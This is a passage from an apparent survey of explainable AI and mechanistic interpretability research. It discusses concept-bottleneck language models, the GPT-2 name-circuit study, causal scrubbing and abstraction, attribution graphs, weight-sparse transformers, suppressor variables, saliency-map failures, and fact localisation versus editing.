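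John Hewitt, who had devised the control task for probes, made a more radical proposal in 2025 with Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, the lead author of TCAV. They argued that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should coin new words, both for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word for response length and another for variety, then used the words to control its answers. Both words stand for ideas people already have, so the demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word from people, but not that people can learn one from a model.

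The proposal also gives up some of the original appeal of concepts. The eye doctor could criticise the retinopathy model because she already knew what an aneurysm was. A new word might describe the model more accurately, but she would have to learn it before she could use it to check the model.

### Language models with concepts built in

Developers can avoid some of this mismatch by training a model to use human categories from the start. Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody knew how to do this for many modern models, including large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to do so for language models. Julius Adebayo, lead author of the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, co-wrote it.

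Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Since no large enough list of concepts existed, the team extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a concept module between the transformer and the layer that produces the logits, so that each logit is an exact sum:

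*logit = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else*

A user can therefore see how much each named concept added to the score for a token, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output. Madsen and colleagues report that the module lowered performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow as they increased training compute about a thousandfold. Larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

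These results are evidence against the assumption that larger models must give up more to be interpretable. Steerling-8B is still a long way from a model that a person could follow from start to finish. It has far too many concepts to keep in mind, and its "everything else" term raises the same question as leakage. Other researchers have trained language models in which most weights are zero, which makes circuits easier to trace but doesn't tie them to human words.

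The sum is also exact only for the last step. If "negation" is one of the concepts, a user could see how much it contributed to labeling "The film was not good" as "Negative". But an ordinary transformer would still have detected the negation, and the sum doesn't explain how.

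## Circuit analysis: an explanation gives the steps of the computation

The image model CLIP learned to match pictures with the text that appeared beside them on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but as Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons inside the model that respond to both images and text. Knowing this, they could predict how CLIP would treat other labelled objects.

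Circuit researchers want to know a model's internal steps because two models can behave alike for different reasons, and those reasons determine how each will handle untested inputs. For example, another classifier could give the same answers as CLIP on ordinary photographs without having the same kinds of neurons. Kästner and Crook give the example of an airport weapons scanner, which developers can't test on every possible bag. Neural networks suit this kind of study unusually well because researchers can intervene on any part of them.

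### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Chris Olah, quoted in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), explains the field's comparison of neural networks to compiled software, in which the parameters are the program and the architecture is the machine that runs it. Someone who has only a compiled file can run it, pause it, overwrite its memory, and gradually work out readable source code. The comparison is imperfect because nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be no readable version to recover.

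Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, which turns text into probabilities for the next token, and leaves out the rest of the system, such as tools and repeated sampling. They accept this as a limitation, since people mostly deal with whole systems, whose behaviour may be hard to work out from the model alone.

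An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, so a rule of thumb that helps people predict the model but corresponds to nothing inside it doesn't qualify. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes from input to output without gaps. This rules out correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and temperature, and purposes, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it is wrong. The claim "removing these three heads will make the model ignore 'not'" could easily fail such a test, but "the middle layers help with negation" is so vague that hardly any result would contradict it.

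The causal-mechanistic condition comes from the new mechanists, philosophers of science who studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. In Rabiza's account, scientists divide a system's job into smaller jobs (decomposition), find the part that does each one (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Circuit researchers at OpenAI have tried all three steps. They worked out how part of a vision network detects curves, then wrote the same algorithm into a new network from scratch.

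The new mechanists also accept that every explanation stops at parts the field treats as basic. A biologist can explain the heart without explaining atoms, and a circuit researcher may stop at attention heads. An explanation "without gaps" is therefore one that leaves out no steps at the chosen level of detail.

### A circuit for choosing a name

GPT-2 Small correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how. They built sentences of this kind from 15 templates and called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

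A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this.

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | Links the second "John" to the first, signalling that the name is repeated |
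| Induction | Detects the same repetition by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | Carries this signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers stop working |

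They found these heads by path patching, a more selective form of patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement affected only a chosen route, such as the direct one from that head to the logits, and other heads still received the original output. If the margin between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the route had contributed to it.

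The team started at the output and worked backwards. Three late heads directly raised the logit of the right name, and the team called these name movers. Four earlier heads determined where the name movers attended, and still earlier heads supplied those four with information. Much of this information was a pointer to the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

### Three tests of a circuit

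Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, removes information about which names appear but keeps whatever is the same in all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

In their tests, *F* is the average margin between the two names, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *K* is a set of heads from the circuit:

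*faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|*

*incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

*importance of head v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|*

The faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's margin.

The completeness criterion checks whether an explanation has missed a spare mechanism. It is unrelated to completeness in attribution, where scores add up to a total. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one. An explanation containing just one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model works as before using the other circuit. Similarly, when the team disabled all the name movers in GPT-2, the margin fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

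The circuit did well on completeness in tests that removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind, but badly in a search for the most damaging sets. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Every head passed the third test, minimality, which requires a head to have substantial importance for some set *K*, but a few heads changed the margin by only about 1%.

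A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when it leaves out heads that researchers have good evidence for. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The simpler circuit did worse than the full one on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole kinds of heads.

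Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The explanation is still incomplete because they didn't investigate what the MLPs contribute, and the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, it is at best a partial mechanistic explanation.

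The circuit has since become so well known that it is a poor test for AI systems that search for circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of it, which names several of the right kinds of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether they had found the right heads. Redwood also developed a stricter test, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which also checks whether each head does what the researchers claim. If an explanation is right, many activations should be interchangeable, so the researchers swap all of those and see whether the model still works.

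Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher would:

1. Start at D and work back towards the input.
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and treat B's in the same way, using the second number.
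3. Take the second and third numbers that A receives from a random input, since only the first should matter to A, and randomise B's irrelevant numbers too.
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
5. Make all these replacements in the same run, repeat the process many times, and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

Redwood's researchers prefer to replace activations with ones from other real inputs, because zeros or averages can put a network into states it never normally reaches. The replacement has realistic values but carries no information about the current input.

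They tried the test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two broad versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance. A more detailed version preserved 72%, so some of the details were wrong or missing. In a two-layer model, a simple version of the standard account of induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, preserved only 35% of performance. Reaching 86% took several additions, such as letting a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

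A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. Leaving out a component that works against the right answer can even raise the score.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted not knowing what the percentages meant, though they seemed too low for the explanations to be basically correct. Shlegeris later wrote that the results had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research, and suggested that few others adopted the test partly because it made their explanations look bad. The test has had some successes on toy models, including an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic.

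### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes changes that shouldn't affect the output. Researchers can also make changes that should affect it in a particular way, and check whether they do. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose as a theoretical foundation for the whole field (*Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates it with a tiny network that outputs True only when both of its inputs are 1. The network adds the activations of its two hidden units, *h₁* and *h₂*, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is positive.

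| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network always gives the correct output. A natural explanation is that *h₁* stores the first input, *h₂* stores the second, and the output combines them. An interchange intervention (another name for patching) tests this by copying activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input.

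Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), and we replace the base's value of *h₁* with the source's. If *h₁* stores the first input, the network should answer True, as it does when both inputs are 1. Instead it computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers False, so the explanation is wrong even though it predicts every ordinary answer correctly.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the expected output. In this network, 30 of the 32 possible swaps of a single unit give the expected answer, for an accuracy of 94%, even though the explanation is false. The percentage means little without a baseline, since a network that always answered False would score 75%.

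The network does store the two inputs separately, but its weights rotate them by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both. If a researcher undoes the rotation, makes the swap, and then reapplies the rotation, every swap works. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation in larger networks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this method to the language model Alpaca.

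Even perfect accuracy can leave it unclear what a model represents. In one experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The method found, with 100% accuracy, what looked like a representation of whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". On closer inspection, it was two representations, one for each word.

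Researchers also have to choose the algorithm to test, and even a good test can't confirm the right algorithm if no one thinks of it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate.

### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

The 87% score for the name circuit also depends on choices that Wang and colleagues could have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six of them:

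- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what value to put in place of an activation
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

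When Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit, some ways of ablating the model gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating every token position lowered it. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' claim, which specified particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%.

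Scores also varied between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The average of 87% therefore combines sentences where the circuit favours the right name far more strongly than the model does with others where it does far worse.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers claim that particular connections matter, they should ablate connections. Other choices depend on the question. If researchers replace the missing activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. If they use averages over similar sentences instead, that information is still there, and the circuit only has to determine which name.

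The problem remains even when researchers know the algorithm. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zeros, which breaks the program, but not if they replace it with the activation from another input, which changes nothing. The replacement, or ablation, value therefore plays much the same role as a baseline in saliency research, and a circuit score is just as hard to interpret if researchers don't report that value.

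*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers formal statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. In two of these circuits, researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. Some published circuits may therefore include many unnecessary connections.

### Attribution graphs

These tests become much harder to run on large models. The number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the number of sets of heads to remove grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. A single head can also do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic developed for larger models, including its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

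They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using millions of learned units. Circuit researchers call these units features, though they belong to a description of the model's internals, not to the input. Only a small number are active at any token, and many respond to something recognisable. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

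For a particular prompt, the researchers then replace the MLPs with these features, fix the attention patterns at their original values, and add an error term wherever the imitation is inaccurate. The result is an attribution graph, which has arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is:

*contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t*

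The contributions to each feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, tokens and other nodes, and what remains explains 20% less of the behaviour.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They pass through features that promote each word's first letter, then combine in features that promote "DAG".

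The method explains a particular output in a fairly large model, but it leaves much of the computation unexplained. Without the error terms, the best version for an 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original model only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions. In graphs for that model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. For Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the MLPs' output. With the error terms, the graph matches the model's output exactly, but only because the researchers built it to.

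Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the effects in the graph with those in the model. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over further layers, so the graphs are much less reliable about distant effects. In individual case studies, the researchers usually changed several features together and used the layer where the effect was largest. Both choices make it easier for an explanation to pass, and the researchers describe the checks as very coarse.

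Because the method fixes attention, it can also miss the main step. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph mainly showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, not how it knew that 1945 was correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the graphs.

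### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach and trained models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and the model was less able to spread one concept across many neurons.

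They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model chooses.

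Ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and ablating the circuits badly damaged it. But Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, and they acknowledge that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

More convincing evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model write too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising failure is a harder test of an explanation than scoring well under ablation.

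The explanations are still limited to small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

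Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to compete with the best models. They have instead tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The approach worked less well on a second task. They suggest using the approach on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would mean giving up on a full explanation of the larger model.

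## When one word names different things: faithfulness, feature, mechanism

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their name circuit by removing the rest of the model's heads and checking that the output stayed much the same. Saliency researchers often measure faithfulness by removing the inputs with the highest scores and checking that the output changes. Both groups can report high faithfulness without agreeing on an explanation, because one is evaluating a set of attention heads and the other a list of words. Researchers also use "feature" and "mechanism" to refer to different things. Some of the communities' arguments are therefore about what to explain rather than how well someone has explained it.

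### Four meanings of "faithful"

| Meaning | Test | What passing means for "The film was not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the output changes | "Not" has the highest score, and the label changes without it |
| Reasoning | Compare the explanation with how the model reached its decision | The explanation is that "not" reverses "good", and the model does reverse it |
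| Same output | Run the explanation without the rest of the model | The named heads still produce "Negative" when researchers ablate the others |
| Same steps | Compare intermediate values with the model's at every layer | The explanation predicts the activations at each layer as well as the label |

Most people probably expect the word to have the second meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's decision, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided.

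Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard test for faithfulness in this sense. Researchers instead relied on three assumptions: that models that make the same predictions reason the same way, that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and that each part of an input contributes independently. Deletion tests depend on the third assumption, which fails for "not good" because "not" changes the meaning of "good".

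Two programs can sort every list correctly but take different steps. Given the list (3, 2, 1), a program that swaps the smallest number into first place finishes after one swap. A program that only swaps neighbours has reached (2, 3, 1) after one swap and needs two more. A description of the first program predicts every output of the second but gets its steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching steps explanatory faithfulness, which they define as a close match between the explanation's activations and the model's at each layer.

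A transcoder can match a network's output at every layer and still use a different method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) took a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with one unit for positive values and another for negative values. Olah then trained a transcoder to reproduce the layer's output with as few active units as possible. When 5% of the training data was the same list, three 1s followed by zeros, the transcoder learned a unit that recognised the whole list and produced the answer at once, even though the original network had memorised nothing.

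Anthropic's attribution graphs rely on transcoders that can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that works through a known chain of steps. A transcoder of this kind replaced those steps with direct shortcuts. Common penalties for using many units encourage such shortcuts, and preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models.

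In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) doubt that layers are the right places to compare, because the same computation can take one layer or several. They would instead require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the model does, within a chosen tolerance and on chosen data.

Another weakness of the same-output test is that pruning a model down to a small part that works alone may create a circuit rather than find one. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites evidence that similar methods can get good performance on vision tasks out of a network with random weights.

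Madsen and colleagues separate causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, an explanation can state its contribution to a logit exactly even though the label is incomplete. People also ask whether the reasoning a language model writes out is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which different measures of this kind of faithfulness gave conflicting results on the same data.

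Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to every method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. That is sensible, but a reader can't interpret a degree of faithfulness without knowing which kind of faithfulness is meant.

### "Feature" and "mechanism"

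In saliency research, a feature is part of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income. In circuit research it is something inside the model, and Joshi and colleagues list four candidates: a neuron, a direction in activation space, a unit in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. Researchers can intervene on all four, but the four have little else in common.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers three working definitions of "feature" because its authors weren't confident in any single one. A feature could be any function of the input, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count. It could be a property that people recognise as a concept. It could also be a property that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to, in which case some features may have no human name.

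Barez and colleagues now define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, the start of a phrase doesn't seem to be a feature of BERT's final layer. A probe could detect it there, but deleting it did not harm BERT's word predictions. Someone who only requires a feature to be decodable would call it one, even if they agreed with Barez and colleagues on every measurement.

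Saphra and Wiegreffe found that "mechanism" can mean anything from a description of a model's internals to a causal claim. Even among researchers who insist on causes, one may be satisfied with a list of the attention heads that matter, while another wants the algorithm those heads carry out.

Outside the circuit community, "mechanism" may refer to something that isn't in the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the word both for a bank's lending model and for a natural process, such as how genes affect a patient's response to a cancer drug.

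### Describing the model or the data

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Shapley values that fill in missing inputs differently. The interventional version ignores correlations between the missing inputs and the known ones, so it may test the model on combinations that never occur. The observational version accounts for those correlations, which is why it credited inputs that Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model did not use.

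The interventional and observational versions each did better on one of two tasks. In the first, Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs of a loan model for each applicant and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of those 40. The applicant needs to know about the bank's model, while the biologist wants to know about the genes and would accept any model that helps find them.

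The gene result also depended on the kind of model. The first model tended to select a single gene from each correlated group. When Chen and colleagues used a model that shares weight within a group, the model itself spread the credit across the correlated genes.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial. Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the application, which seems right for these cases. But both versions assign credit in ways that some researchers consider mistaken, so choosing between "the model" and "the data" doesn't resolve the whole disagreement.

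### An input that predicts nothing alone

Suppose a sensor reads *x₁ = y + d*, where *y* is the quantity someone wants to predict and *d* is interference. A second sensor picks up only the interference, so *x₂ = d*. The interference is independent of *y*. The best model subtracts one reading from the other:

*y = x₁ − x₂*

If *y* is 3 and *d* is 2, the sensors read 5 and 2, and the model correctly outputs 3. It gives *x₂* a weight of −1, although *x₂* alone carries no information about *y*. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes such inputs, called suppressor variables, as independent of the target but informative once another input is known.

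*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted might wrongly conclude that the second was involved in the disease.

The table shows the credit that different methods give for the readings 5 and 2. It assumes that the baseline is zero and that *y* and *d* are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance.

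| Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients or interventional Shapley | 5 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Pattern measures how each input varies with the model's output across the data. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models. They use the model's output rather than the true label because an explanation based on the label would describe the task instead of the model.

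*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) treats any credit for *x₂* as an error. It argues that a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people use the scores to check models, look for scientific hypotheses and decide what to change. Observational Shapley values fail this test too, even though Chen and colleagues consider them true to the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple case with correlated noise that most of the methods it studies credit a suppressor.

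Chen and colleagues, by contrast, count an attribution as true to the model if it credits the inputs the model uses, and this model uses *x₂*. An attribution that credits *x₂* also passes a deletion test, because setting *x₂* to zero changes the answer from 3 to 5. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in deletion tests.

Both sides can be right, because *x₂* can change in two ways. If someone alters only the second sensor's reading, the output changes, but if the interference changes, both readings shift by the same amount and the output stays the same. A developer deciding which sensor to unplug needs to know that the output depends on the second reading, so a score of 0 would mislead them. A score of −2 would mislead a scientist looking for causes of *y*.

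This also matters for discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex might be using sex to predict performance, or it might be removing the influence of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues point out that the second use would make the output less dependent on sex. A regulator who sees only the score can't tell which the model is doing.

### Saliency maps that follow the picture

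Some saliency maps may describe neither the model nor the data very well. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks. The AUC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on both animals, which shows that they had learned to rely on it.

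Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the methods gave its area about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether it had been informative or uninformative during training explained at most 3%.

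Someone using the maps to look for a learned shortcut would see nearly the same thing whether or not the network had learned one. This is so even if bright pixels contribute to the output whatever the network learned, as a defender could argue. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, even though the pictures looked the same.

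The tests used one type of network, the methods' default settings, and scores without their signs. In the 2018 sanity checks, the signs changed much more than the overall picture did. Other choices could therefore give better results, but people who use saliency maps to look for shortcuts often work in roughly this way.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Circuit researchers have also treated two measurements as if they measured the same thing. They locate facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. They give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add noise to "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brings the answer back, those layers carried information about the fact.

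The editing method ROME changes a fact by rewriting weights in one MLP layer, and its inventors used tracing to choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where editing works best. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly, and used ROME at different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

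Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked very well at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when they used other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing was most useful when they designed the edit to resemble it, by adding noise to the subject of the prompt. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

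Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model as it answers a prompt, while editing shows where changing the weights will change the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that these locations can differ because many layers could store a fact, and an edit to one layer can override what others have added to the residual stream. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was originally stored in that layer, though many studies have used edits to check such claims. These results come from short factual prompts and two older models, so they don't show that locating a fact never helps with editing it.

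### What remains after naming the object

Tracing and editing don't conflict once researchers say which question they are asking. The scores for *x₂* don't conflict either, since −2 describes the effect of changing a single reading and 0 describes an association across the data. Arguments about whether "features" are real would be shorter if people said whether they meant pixels, directions or dictionary units.

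Other disagreements are about facts. The network in Olah's example didn't memorise the list, so a transcoder that does is wrong about how the network works under any definition of "mechanism". The saliency maps in Clark and colleagues' study were poor at revealing a learned shortcut, and a clearer definition of "important" wouldn't make them better at it.

People also disagree about what is worth explaining. Chen and colleagues think that most users of explainable AI want to know about the model. Haufe and colleagues reply that a doctor can't learn from the model alone whether a treatment will help, nor can a regulator learn whether a hiring system is unfair. They want researchers to define the question before choosing a method. If the loan applicant wants this bank to change its decision, Chen and colleagues seem right. But an applicant who wants to become less likely to default needs to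 know what causes defaults, and an accurate account of the bank's model may not help with that.

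## Whether an explanation has to be understood by people

A correct account of a bank's model is no use to a loan applicant who can't follow it. Researchers in human-centred XAI count that as a failed explanation. Many circuit and language researchers worry more about the opposite case, in which an account is clear and convincing but false.

### Explaining to someone

The human-centred view draws on the social sciences. In an influential 2019 review, the computer scientist Tim Miller described explanation as a kind of conversation. People pick out a few causes from many, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them a loan may well mean "Why me, when my neighbour got one?", and a complete list of the factors in the decision wouldn't answer that.

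If explaining is a form of communication, researchers have to test explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues summarise three levels of evaluation that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people use them on a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed score, such as sparsity or faithfulness, instead of human participants. Scores take little effort to compute, but researchers can use them to tell whether an explanation helps anyone only if somebody has checked that higher scores go with better human performance.

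Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. A radiologist who had already found the lesion learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next.

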